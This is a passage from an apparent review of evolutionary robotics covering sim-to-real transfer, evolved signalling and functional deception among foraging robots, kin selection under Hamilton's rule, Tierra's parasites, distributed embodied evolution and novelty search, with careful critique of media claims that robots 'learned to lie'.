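| From simulation, perfect sensors | 9.5% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| From simulation, added noise | 6.5% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| From simulation, recorded readings | 85.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% |

In navigation, populations that began at random found better behaviours than those first evolved in an inaccurate simulation, which stayed within a range of behaviours that rarely worked on the real robot. Using recorded sensor readings more than doubled the success rate. Adding noise did not help, which seems to conflict with Jakobi's results, although this noise was not based on measurements of the real sensors.

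The comparison is weaker than the large differences suggest, because all five runs in each row of the table started from the same simulated controller. They show how well that one controller could be improved on hardware, but another from the same simulator might have done much better or worse. In homing and aggregation, the starting point made no statistically significant difference.

Silva and colleagues conclude that capable controllers evolved in an hour or less for every task. But in the homing task, each run produced about four to eight successful tests out of 120, and a favourable starting position may have helped some of those. The robots were still not driving reliably to the target at the end of the hour.

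Evolution on hardware can also respond to damage that no simulator included. After an hour of evolving aggregation, the researchers limited one wheel of one, two or all three robots to between 50 and 75 per cent of its normal speed and let evolution continue for another hour. The success rate was 3.0 per cent with one damaged robot, 11.3 per cent with two, and 14.7 per cent with three, which is no worse than for undamaged robots. The robots exchanged genomes by radio, and controllers from two healthy robots made the damaged one drive in circles. When more robots were damaged, evolution explored a wider range of behaviours. The successful groups still took longer to gather because of their slower wheels.

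Controllers evolved on real robots can still have the problem that Thompson's chip had. They can come to depend on the quirks of one robot, floor or room, and researchers can't detect this from the score unless the tests include others.

### Transfer of evolved bodies and signals

Experimenters who evolve the body as well as the controller cannot test every individual on hardware, because they would have to build each one. They can, however, build and test a single finished design. Cheney and colleagues describe an earlier soft robot that Jonathan Hiller and Hod Lipson evolved in simulation. Researchers manufactured it and ran it in a pressure chamber, where its material swelled and shrank by 20 per cent. It did not yet work outside the chamber.

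Work from 2025 and 2026 treats transfer from simulation to hardware as a largely open problem. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey of methods for designing bodies and controllers together, calls the gap between simulation and hardware a major challenge and suggests modular hardware that researchers can quickly reassemble to test new designs. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025) warns that repeated physical tests can be too expensive for humanoid robots, and that a more realistic simulator alone cannot guarantee that each body will behave correctly.

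*Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) evolved soft bodies around a single controller that had learned to drive many different bodies. It lists the lack of any transfer to reality as an important limitation, and suggests that such a controller might narrow the gap between simulation and reality because it already works with a wide range of bodies and terrain. This is plausible, but the variation came from the same simulator, so a flaw common to all the simulated bodies would remain. Measured success rates for evolved bodies on real hardware seem scarce.

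Some researchers have tested transfer between two simulators instead, which is cheaper and can still reveal what a controller depends on. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) tested two simulated robots that had evolved together to find food and signal to each other. Without retraining, their communication worked only partly in the new simulator. The paper hypothesizes that the signal still carried its information but the receiving robot could no longer use it, because part of its meaning had come from where and how the robots moved in the original world. If so, an experimenter cannot tell what a signal means from the signal alone, and has to observe how other robots respond to it in the surroundings where it evolved. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) examines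 a similar move, from a flat world without realistic physics to one with friction, collisions and inertia.

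## Robots that mislead and hide information from one another

An evolving robot's surroundings can include other evolving robots. Unlike a wall or a lamp, these robots change from one generation to the next, so a behaviour that scores well at first may score badly once they respond to it differently. Robots can also evolve ways of influencing one another that the fitness function does not measure, as long as the influence affects something it does measure.

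### Food, poison and a blue light

In the foraging experiment of Floreano and colleagues, ten robots shared a 3-by-3-metre arena, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which the robots could see from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell food from poison only once it reached the paper disc underneath, so one that just steered towards red light was about as likely to reach the poison as the food.

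Since the score depended only on time spent at the food and at the poison, switching on the blue light did not directly affect it. A light at the food could help other robots avoid the poison, but it could also harm the feeding robot, because only eight of the ten robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away.

A robot's interests can differ from its colony's. Suppose, in a made-up example, that seven robots are feeding and three are still searching. If the seven keep their lights off, each scores 1 point per step and the colony scores 7. If they turn them on and the other three arrive, ten robots compete for eight places, so each scores 0.8 on average and the colony scores 8. Turning on the lights raises the colony's total by a seventh but lowers the average score of the robots that were already feeding by a fifth.

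The version of the experiment determines which of these interests selection favours. The related robots in a colony had identical genomes. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations of relatedness and selection in 20 separate populations for 500 generations. They also ran controls with the blue lights disabled, to measure how well robots foraged without signals.

| Robots in a colony | Parents | Where robots lit up | Foraging compared with disabled lights |
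|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near the food in 12 populations, near the poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from the food | Worse |

The invented numbers account for this pattern fairly well. When selection acts on colonies, every robot in a colony has the same chance of becoming a parent, so a robot gains nothing by keeping a companion away from the food. When selection acts on individual clones, each clone arrives early in some trials and late in others, so over ten trials its genome averages about 0.7 points per step without the light and 0.8 with it. Lighting up puts a feeding robot at a disadvantage only when its companions are unrelated and selection acts on individuals, because the extra points then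 go to other genomes.

### Two signalling systems

Robots drove towards blue light in the 12 populations of clones that signalled food under colony selection, and avoided it in seven of the eight that signalled poison. Average performance was higher in the food-signalling populations (259.6) than in the poison-signalling ones (197.0). Floreano and colleagues think signalling food probably worked better because a robot could keep its light on for as long as it fed. The blue light also remained easy to see when feeding robots blocked the view of the food's red light.

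None of the eight poison-signalling populations switched to the better system of signalling food in the last 200 generations. Robots would avoid the food if only the signal changed, because they would still avoid blue light, and they would drive towards the poison if only the response changed. To switch, a population would have to change both at once or go through a period of lower scores.

Robots switched from signalling poison to signalling food more easily where the poison signal was weaker. Clones selected by colony lit up for 82.3 per cent of the time that they detected poison, compared with 18.3 per cent for clones selected individually and 24.0 per cent for unrelated robots selected by colony. Three populations of individually selected clones and one of unrelated robots switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations, presumably because giving up their weaker poison signal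 did them less harm.

Chance events in the first few generations can decide which signalling system a population evolves. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved groups of 20 cloned simulated robots that could emit blue and green light. There was one food source and no poison, and robots could detect the food only when they were on top of it. After 1,000 generations, robots in all 20 populations used one colour to mark the food. In nine populations, they also showed the other colour while searching, which signalled to other robots where there was no food.

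The two kinds of population had begun to diverge within the first ten generations. When the experimenters blocked the second colour, performance fell in every generation after the first in the nine populations that used it, but never changed significantly in the other 11. The simpler one-signal system was more efficient, with an average performance of 0.196 against 0.168 for the two-signal system.

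Populations with two signals outperformed those with one when Wischmann and colleagues put ten robots from one population and ten from another in the same arena, reversing the earlier ranking. Performance fell by 43.6 per cent to 0.111 in the populations with one signal, and by 16.1 per cent to 0.14 in those with two. The robots had never encountered other populations during their evolution, so the second signal's advantage in competition was a by-product.

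### Lights away from the food

Unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations, and they foraged worse than robots with disabled lights. The drop in foraging is good evidence that the lights misled other robots. If the robots had only stopped signalling at the food, the others would have searched without help and should have done about as well as the robots with disabled lights.

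In 17 of the 20 populations, robots still tended to drive towards such a light rather than ignore or avoid it. Floreano and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Early in evolution, robots switched their lights on at random. Robots gathered at the food, so there was more blue light there than elsewhere, and selection favoured robots that drove towards it. Once they did, a light far from the food could draw competitors away. The attraction weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, so the populations may still have been adapting when the experiment ended.

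### How an accidental cue faded

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested the first part of this explanation. They used nearly the same set-up, again with 20 populations and 500 generations, but only unrelated robots and individual selection.

In the first experiment, robots could not control their lights. Each light had a one-half probability of being on at every step, wherever the robot was. Blue light still became a guide to the food, because robots stayed there once they had found it. If half the robots are at the food, on a disc that covers about 2.4 per cent of the arena, blue light is about 40 times as dense on the disc as elsewhere. In the experiment, blue light was significantly brighter near the food in every generation after the second, and after the ninth the robots drove towards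 the light more often than away from it.

To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue light. If $p_q$ is the fraction of the time that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$, the information is

$$I = \frac{\ln 4 - H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is highest when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and $I$ is then 0. $I$ reaches 1 when the food is always in the quarter with the same rank. For example, an index of 0.12 means that the food is in the brightest quarter about 52 per cent of the time, if the other three are equally likely. Chance would give 25 per cent.

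In the second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. For the first three generations, the robots lit up about half the time everywhere. As they got better at finding the food, the information rose to its maximum of about 0.12 in generation 16. More robots then crowded around the food, selection favoured those that lit up less, and the information fell steeply until generation 46. From generation 53 onwards, robots lit up much less near the food than near the poison, and almost always significantly less than in the rest of the arena.

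The robots' response to the light changed later than their emission of it. Attraction to the light rose until generation 36 and then declined until generation 200, whereas in the first experiment, with random lights, it kept rising. Mitri (2009) gives the same order of events in her doctoral thesis. Accidental cues first made foraging more efficient, which led to competition near the food, and this competition drove the evolution of signals and responses.

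The robots' lights always gave some information about where the food was, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback that weakened selection against lighting up at the food. A robot that lights up there loses points only if other robots respond. As more robots stayed dark at the food, blue light became a poorer guide to it, so robots responded to the light less and those that still lit up lost fewer points. Eventually selection removed such robots no faster than mutation produced new ones.

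The timing fits this explanation, but the direct evidence for it is modest. If the explanation is right, selection against lighting up at the food should be stronger when robots are more attracted to the light. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

Mitri and colleagues also tested the role of mutation by cutting the mutation and crossover rates to a hundredth of their usual values from generation 250 onwards. They waited until then because populations with such low rates from the start were not varied enough to evolve good foraging. By the end, robots lit up near the food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12, which supports the idea that mutation was maintaining some of the lighting there. But neither the information in the lights nor the robots' attraction to them fell significantly. Robots with fewer mutations also foraged better,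 so more of them gathered at the food, which made up for each one lighting up less often.

Weak selection also left the robots very varied. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Blue light tended to repel 32.6 per cent of the robots, and 36.1 per cent were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average.

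The information index alone cannot distinguish a helpful signal from a misleading one, because it measures only how predictable the food's position is relative to the light. If the brightest quarter were always opposite the food, the index would still be 1, even though a robot that moved towards the light would always go the wrong way. The robots' continued slight attraction to blue light suggests that the light still pointed towards the food more often than not.

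### The claim that the robots learned to lie

Popular Science wrote that the robots in the 2009 study "learned to lie to each other". According to the magazine, the experimenters had programmed the first generation to switch on the light at the food, and the robots later abandoned this, which would mean that honest robots became dishonest. But both papers say that the first generation had random genomes. *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) gets this right and, despite its headline, describes the experiment mostly accurately.

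The magazine gets other details wrong. It describes 1,000 robots in ten groups, but there were 100 groups of ten, and they evolved in simulation. It also says that a third of the robots developed an aversion to the light in order to look for the liars. Mitri and colleagues did find that about a third avoided the light, while a slightly larger group was strongly attracted to it, but they attribute this variety to weak selection.

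MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* reported that related robots in the 2007 study helped their own clan and used their lights to lure away outsiders that the experimenters had introduced. The paper describes no such test. Helpful and misleading signals evolved in separate populations, and the misleading ones appeared in colonies of unrelated robots. A robot also could not have treated relatives and strangers differently, because its controller received only the amounts of red and blue light around it and whether it was touching food or poison.

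The two studies have different main findings, although accounts of this work often merge them. In the 2007 study, unrelated robots lit up away from the food and foraged worse than robots without lights, which suggests that the signals were misleading. In the 2009 study, robots concealed the food by lighting up less when they were at it. But a robot that goes dark at the food and keeps some of its original random flashing elsewhere will also light up mostly away from the food, so it is not certain that the flashing in the 2007 study evolved because it drew competitors away.

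Floreano and colleagues call the signals deceptive in the sense that biologists use for animals, which depends on a signal's effect on the receiver, not on intention. Neither study shows that the robots intended to deceive. A person who lies knows the truth and wants somebody else to believe something false, but these controllers had 30 or 33 weights, and nothing in their inputs or outputs represented what another robot believed. Saying that the robots "learned" to deceive is also misleading, because a robot's weights did not change during its life.

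### Predators and prey

Conflict between robots in the foraging experiments was a side effect of crowding, but in predator and prey experiments the scoring itself sets the robots against each other. Floreano and Keller describe one in which populations of 80 predators and 80 prey evolved alongside each other. A predator scored more the sooner it touched its prey, and a prey robot scored more the longer it avoided being touched. Each robot had a series of two-minute contests against the best opponents from each of the previous five generations.

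The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view and could see the prey, which carried a black stick, from up to 100 cm away. The prey could drive twice as fast but could detect a predator only within half a centimetre. The experimenters ran ten replicates of 100 generations in simulation and three of 25 generations with physical robots.

In one of the simulated runs, the strategies changed as follows:

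1. Both predators and prey mostly turned on the spot.
2. The prey began to drive fast around the arena, and the predators tracked them by sight and moved to intercept them.
3. The predators became so good at this that they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls.
4. The prey stayed still and backed away when a predator approached. This failed when the predator came from a side without sensors.
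5. The prey went back to driving at full speed, now along the walls. The predators backed against a wall and waited for them, which Floreano and Keller call a "spider" strategy.
6. The prey spun in place, so that a predator was less likely to reach a side without sensors. When the prey detected a predator, they backed away while facing it with their six-sensor side.

The spider strategy worked because the fast-moving prey noticed the predator too late. The robots detected objects by reflected infrared light, and the predator's dark body reflected less of it than the white wall behind it.

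The predators lost the ability to avoid walls for much the same reason that the robots in the 2009 study never went completely dark. The predators usually caught the prey before they could hit a wall, so a predator that could not avoid walls scored about as well as one that could. The ability was therefore useless, at least until the prey changed their behaviour, and selection no longer removed mutations that damaged it.

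None of the strategies was stable. A predator's fitness depends on the prey it meets, so its score can fall even if its behaviour stays the same, and a steady average score can hide continual change on both sides. Testing against opponents from the last five generations helps prevent robots from forgetting how to deal with recent strategies, but not those that vanished earlier. This may be one reason variants of old strategies came back.

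### Pushing tokens together

Robots can also evolve to help one another when helping isn't part of the score. Floreano and Keller report experiments with groups of ten Alice robots, each about the size of a sugar cube, that earned points by pushing tokens to a white wall. A robot could push a small token alone and earn 1 point. Pushing a large token took at least two robots and earned every robot in the group 1 point, including those that had not helped.

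When the arena contained only large tokens, robots in all 20 replicates evolved to work together to push them. Biologists call this cooperation because it benefits both the helper and those it helps. When the arena also contained small tokens, unrelated robots always specialised in the small ones. Large tokens were harder to move and gave the pusher no more points than small ones.

Groups of clones mostly pushed the large tokens even when small ones were available. A large token was worth 10 points to the group and a small one 1. Among clones, all 10 points went to the same genome, while among unrelated robots nine of those points went to other genomes. Each clone could have scored more by pushing small tokens while the others pushed the large ones, so Floreano and Keller call this behaviour altruism, which means helping others to one's own disadvantage.

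### Hamilton's rule

How closely related do robots have to be before helping pays? The biologist William Hamilton gave a general answer in 1964. Helping spreads when

$$rb - c > 0$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to those it helps, and $r$ is their relatedness. Both $c$ and $b$ count in fitness, that is, in success at reproduction.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) designed an experiment that let them set all three quantities. Eight simulated Alice robots pushed food items to a wall. One output of each robot's network determined whether the robot kept or shared the reward for an item. The robot earned $c$ points if it kept the reward, but if it shared, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split $b$ points equally.

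Relatedness in this experiment was the chance that another robot in the group was a clone of the one sharing. The experimenters varied it by mixing clones in different proportions. For example, a group with seven clones and one unrelated robot has $8 \times 7 = 56$ ways of choosing a giver and a receiver, and in $7 \times 6 = 42$ of them both are clones of each other, so $r = 42/56 = 0.75$. The other values of $r$ were 0, about 0.25, about 0.54 and 1.

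Hamilton's rule follows from this accounting. A kept item adds $c$ points to the robot's genome. A shared item adds $b$ points to the group, of which a fraction $r$ goes on average to copies of the same genome. If an item is worth 1 point when kept and 2 when shared, sharing it brings the genome 1.5 points at $r = 0.75$, which is better than keeping it. At $r = 0.25$, sharing brings only 0.5 points, so keeping the item is better.

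Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness ($r$) with five ratios of cost to benefit ($c/b$) and ran each combination in 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Robots came to share most of their items whenever $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and very few whenever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, and the populations varied more than ten times as much as in the other treatments. This is the expected result of drift, since neither sharing nor keeping items had an advantage.

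This outcome would be certain only if sharing could evolve independently of the robots' other behaviour. In a network with 33 weights, many mutations affected other behaviour too. The researchers introduced single mutations into evolved robots and found that more than 40 per cent changed foraging performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60 per cent of cases, a mutation's effect depended on what was at another position in the genome. Hamilton's rule still predicted when altruism would evolve, although its usual derivations assume that mutations have small, independent effects.

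In nature, the value of helping often depends on whether others help too, which is one reason biologists find the gains and losses from helping so hard to measure. The experiment left out this complication. A shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared theirs, so the benefits simply added up.

### Relatedness and reliable signals

In the light experiments, the harms and benefits of signalling came from crowding, and experimenters could not set them directly. The rule still predicts the direction of the effect: signals should become more reliable as relatedness rises. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) tested this in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, using the same five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each. Groups now had eight robots, with room for six at the food, and selection acted on individuals.

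Reliability and foraging performance both rose with relatedness, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.64 respectively. In a second set of populations, whose robots could not see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on performance. This indicates that relatedness improved foraging through the signals. Unrelated robots foraged worse when they could see the light than when they could not, which repeats the 2007 result and strengthens the case that the signals misled them.

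The amount of light robots used was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were. Populations of clones that used more light performed better (a correlation of 0.88), but populations of unrelated robots that used more light performed worse (−0.49). Counting flashes alone would not have been enough to tell the two kinds of population apart. Relatedness, reliability and performance were linked in similar ways when the experimenters deducted 0.04 points for each step a robot had its light on.

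*Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a similar result in living organisms. In a selection experiment with bacteria that coordinate by releasing chemical signals, this signalling partly broke down when relatedness between the interacting bacteria was low. The robot experiments do not represent any particular species. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes the token-pushing work as an abstract model of social animals in general and argues that being abstract does not limit its value. However, he sees serious limits to what evolving robots can reveal about deeper questions in biology.

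Relatedness does not always produce cooperation. It clearly did in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, as it had in the token-pushing experiments. Robots paired with clones evolved to help their partners at high rates, while those paired with unrelated robots helped less than expected by chance. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, however, clones often failed to cooperate. Robots could hunt hares or stags, but catching a stag required both partners. When all the robots began as hare hunters, pairs of clones evolved the cooperative strategy in only four of 30 runs. When they began with random behaviour, stags made up more than half of the catch in 12 of 30 runs. Clones have no reason to exploit each other, but a mutation that makes both try for stags brings no advantage until they can also coordinate well enough to catch one.

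## Selection without a fitness function

Most of the unintended strategies described so far spread because they raised a score, so they might disappear if no score were computed. Researchers have tried two methods that don't use a task score: implicit selection, where programs or robots spread by getting themselves copied, and novelty search.

### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known experiment in implicit selection is Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs built by the biologist Thomas Ray. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that selection by a simulator can never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms cannot "invent their own fitness functions". He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and put it in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions.

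Tierra gives each program a small slice of processor time in turn. When memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It generally takes the oldest first, but programs that make many errors move up the queue. Copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so more than nine in ten copies of the first program were exact, compared with only about one in eleven copies in the foraging experiment with the blue lights.

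A program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run code that belongs to others. It finds the parts it needs by searching for short patterns. In Ray's first program, the pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the program. Flipping one bit turns the first pattern into the second. The program then finds an end marker where its copying routine starts, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and produces offspring that lack the routine. These offspring are parasites that cannot reproduce alone, but if a complete program lies within a few hundred instructions, a parasite finds that program's copying routine and runs it.

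At Ray's mutation rates, that bit should flip in some program about once every three to five million instructions executed. Ray reports that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions.

Parasites do not harm their hosts directly, but they compete with them for space. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, a parasite can reproduce almost twice as fast as its host because it has only slightly more than half as much code to copy. It loses this advantage when hosts become rare, because parasites that cannot find a copying routine make errors and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

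In response, some programs with 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions got round it. Hyper-parasites also evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. *hyper-parasites* (Ray, 1996) shows one producing two offspring at once, using its own processor and a stolen one.

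Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheaters of 27 instructions settled between these neighbours and took control as it passed between them.

Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started a community with complete programs of 20 different sizes and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's. This was a single comparison, so it is only suggestive.

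Tierra had no fitness function, but its programs still exploited one another and the rules for sharing memory. Ray was pleased because he wanted diversity, but someone who wanted programs that copied themselves unaided would have considered the parasites a failure. In Avida, a later system of the same kind, organisms evolved to evade a test that their experimenter used to screen out beneficial mutations.

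Ray also influenced the outcome, even though he didn't score the programs. He made each program's slice of processor time proportional to its length raised to some power, and his choice of power determined whether selection favoured short or long programs. Favouring short programs produced many small parasites, while favouring long ones led, in one run, to programs of more than 23,000 instructions. When the rule favoured neither, programs stayed at about 80 instructions for long periods and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

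Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with about 131,000 random strings of 64 bytes. They repeatedly joined two randomly chosen strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. In about 40 per cent of runs, self-copying programs arose and took over within 16,000 rounds. A string that overwrites its partner with itself becomes more common, so the rules favour copying as soon as it appears, even though the researchers had not made it a goal.

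### Embodied evolution

Robots can copy their genomes into one another, though they cannot build copies of themselves. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) define the term as evolution in which a population of real robots carries out evaluation, selection and reproduction without central control. They wanted to avoid the errors of simulators without spending years on tests. Critics of the field had given an example in which 100 generations would take about five years on one robot. The same work would take 100 robots 18 days in parallel.

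Watson and his colleagues' eight light-seeking robots, which evolved to spin, drew power from an electrified floor. Each kept a tally of virtual energy that rose when the robot reached the light. Robots with more energy broadcast their genes more often and were less likely to accept genes from others. No central computer ranked the robots, but the energy tally still served as a criterion for selection. Watson and his colleagues say that every automated learning method needs feedback.

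Robots that exchange controllers can still use a fitness score to select them. In *Importance of Parameter Settings on the Benefits of Robot-to-Robot Learning* (Heinerman, Haasdijk and Eiben, 2019), simulated robots sent one another their best controllers for collecting pucks. A robot kept a received controller only if it had collected more pucks than the worst of the robot's own controllers.

Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, went further. In their algorithm, mEDEA, robots never measure how well they are doing. Every robot repeats the same steps:

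1. It loads a genome and drives under its control for 400 time steps.
2. While driving, it broadcasts the genome to any robot within radio range, and stores the genomes that it receives.
3. At the end, it deletes its own genome, however well it drove.
4. It picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it slightly and starts again.
5. If it has received no genomes, it stands still until a passing robot supplies one.

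A genome therefore survives only in other robots. If $R$ is the set of robots that received it, and robot $j$ received $n_j$ different genomes altogether, the expected number of copies in the next generation is

$$w = \sum_{j \in R} \frac{1}{n_j}$$

This formula follows from the steps above. A genome that reaches six robots, each of which has received three genomes, leaves two copies on average, while one that reaches a single robot leaves at most one. Selection therefore implicitly favours genomes whose robots meet many others, especially others that have met few robots.

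The formula also implies that selection stops when every robot meets all the others. With $N$ robots, each genome then reaches $N-1$ robots that have each received $N-1$ genomes, so $w = 1$ for every genome and the population drifts. Bredeche and colleagues had this problem in practice when they ran mEDEA on up to 20 physical robots in an arena of 280 by 230 cm, where a robot could meet nearly all the others in one generation. They let each robot store only the first 17 genomes it received, which favoured robots that met others quickly.

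#### Food and a useless landmark

In simulation, Bredeche and colleagues ran 100 robots for 75 generations in an arena with a few obstacles, then introduced an energy limit. Each robot now used one unit of energy per step and gained 100 units from each food item. A robot that ran out of energy stopped and lost its genome. The number of active robots fell sharply, then recovered as the few surviving genomes spread, although three of the 100 runs ended in extinction after the change. The robots had mostly stayed near where they started before the limit, but afterwards they travelled long distances and, under some conditions, drove towards food.

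The robots had no fitness score, so the researchers tested for improvement by making genomes from different generations compete. They took one genome from each of ten generations, put ten copies of each into a new population, switched off mutation and let the robots exchange genomes for 100 generations. Across more than 1,000 of these contests, genomes from later generations ended up with more copies than those from early ones. On average, robots gathered only about as much energy as they used, since time spent collecting a surplus could have been spent meeting others.

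The hidden criterion was clearest in an arena that was empty except for a landmark called the sun. The robots could sense its distance and direction, but it provided no energy or other benefit, and every 50 generations it moved to the opposite end. Bredeche and colleagues examined one randomly chosen run from each of 213 combinations of population size and radio range. In 59 per cent of these runs, the robots came to gather at the sun. In 8 per cent they gathered on the opposite side, and in 3 per cent both behaviours coexisted. Another 10 per cent showed some other behaviour, and 20 per cent ended in extinction. With at least 50 robots, 85 per cent of runs ended with the whole population heading for the sun.

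Every robot can sense the sun, so it makes a good meeting place, and going there spreads a robot's genome even though the sun itself has no value. The physical robots often gathered there too. In one run with 19 of them, the behaviour appeared, collapsed after about seven minutes and then returned. When an experimenter moved the sun, the robots slowly followed. If somebody had used mEDEA to make robots spread out and monitor an area, this crowding would have been an unintended strategy, and they could not have fixed it by correcting the fitness function, because mEDEA has none.

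### Foragers and trackers

Implicit selection can settle on more than one behaviour. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) simulated small colonies of Cyber Rodents, wheeled robots with a camera and an infrared port for exchanging genomes. Four robots shared an arena 2.5 metres square with between 4 and 16 energy sources. Each robot hosted 20 individuals that took turns controlling it, so a colony had 80. Each individual lived for at most 288 seconds.

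Two robots mated by facing each other at close range and exchanging genomes. The fuller a robot's battery, the more likely the mating was to produce offspring. The computer then drew offspring at random to fill the next generation, so robots with more offspring left more descendants without any ranking. The experiment comprised ten runs of 1,000 generations at each of seven food densities.

The individuals differed most in what they did when they saw both an energy source and the back of another robot. Foragers always went for the energy, while trackers followed the other robot if their batteries were full enough and waited for it to turn round. Of the 70 final populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and nine contained distinct groups of both. Mixed populations had the highest average number of offspring at four of the seven food densities.

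To find out why both types persisted, Elfwing and Doya took individuals from one mixed population and tested them together in different proportions, 100 times each. A forager mated about 10 times in its life among other foragers, but almost 13 times among trackers, because the trackers did the waiting. Foragers also had slightly fuller batteries when they mated, at 81 per cent against 77.

The measured number of offspring is close to the number of matings multiplied by the sum of both partners' battery levels. This product is $10 \times (0.81 + 0.81) = 16.2$ for foragers alone and $13 \times (0.77 + 0.77) = 20.0$ for trackers alone, compared with measured averages of about 16 and 20. For a rare forager among trackers, it is $13 \times (0.81 + 0.77) = 20.5$, slightly more than for the trackers. Foragers therefore spread when rare and lose their advantage as they become common. The two types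 did equally well when about a quarter of the population were foragers, or one in each group of four.

Elfwing and Doya compare the foragers to cheats, because they benefit from the trackers' waiting without doing any themselves. This relationship evolved without being designed, although the researchers decided that individuals with a full battery would produce more offspring. Each individual also learned to forage and mate during its life, with rewards of 1 for capturing an energy source and 1 for mating. Low crossover rates probably helped keep the two strategies separate, because frequent crossover would have mixed their genes. The amount of food had no clear effect on which strategies evolved.

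### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's idea of selecting for novelty grew out of Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's research group launched in 2007. Visitors see pictures generated by small neural networks, choose the ones they like, and get mutated versions of them. They can also start from pictures that others have published. Stanley once started from a picture that looked like an alien's face and ended up with a car, whose wheels had developed from the alien's eyes. He had not been looking for a car, and someone who wanted one would have had little reason to choose the alien. Brian Woolley and Stanley later tried to re-evolve some of the published pictures automatically, by selecting for resemblance to them, and usually failed.

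Novelty search replaces the visitor's taste with a calculation. The experimenter first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers $b(x)$ that summarises what controller $x$ did, such as where the robot finished. The computer compares this with the behaviours of the current population and with an archive of behaviours that were novel in earlier generations. The novelty of $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

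$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}\big(b(x),\, b(\mu_i)\big)$$

where $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the controllers whose behaviour was most similar. Suppose that $k$ is 15 and that 100 robots finish within 2 cm of one another in a dead end. Each of them scores at most 2. The first robot to finish 40 cm from everyone else scores at least 40 and becomes a parent. Once 15 of its descendants finish in the same place, its score there falls to nearly zero, and selection favours robots that go somewhere new.

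#### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compared three ways of choosing parents when evolving controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of the algorithm scored controllers by how close the robot finished to the goal, another by how novel its finishing position was, and a third chose parents at random. Each version had 40 runs of up to 250,000 tests.

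In the harder of two mazes, the direct line to the goal ran into dead ends, and the correct route first led away from the goal.

| Selection rule | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice of parents | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty of finishing position | 39 of 40 |

Scoring by distance was no better than choosing at random. A robot in a dead end near the goal scored higher than one halfway along the correct route, so selection kept removing the robots that were making real progress. In an easier maze, distance scoring and novelty search both led to solutions, but novelty search needed about a third as many tests.

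The walls of the maze also helped novelty search by limiting where a robot could finish. Once the search had covered most of those places, one was likely to be the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finishing in new places by driving farther away. Novelty search then succeeded in only about one run in twenty, which was not clearly better than selection by distance.

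### MAP-Elites and the robot on its elbows

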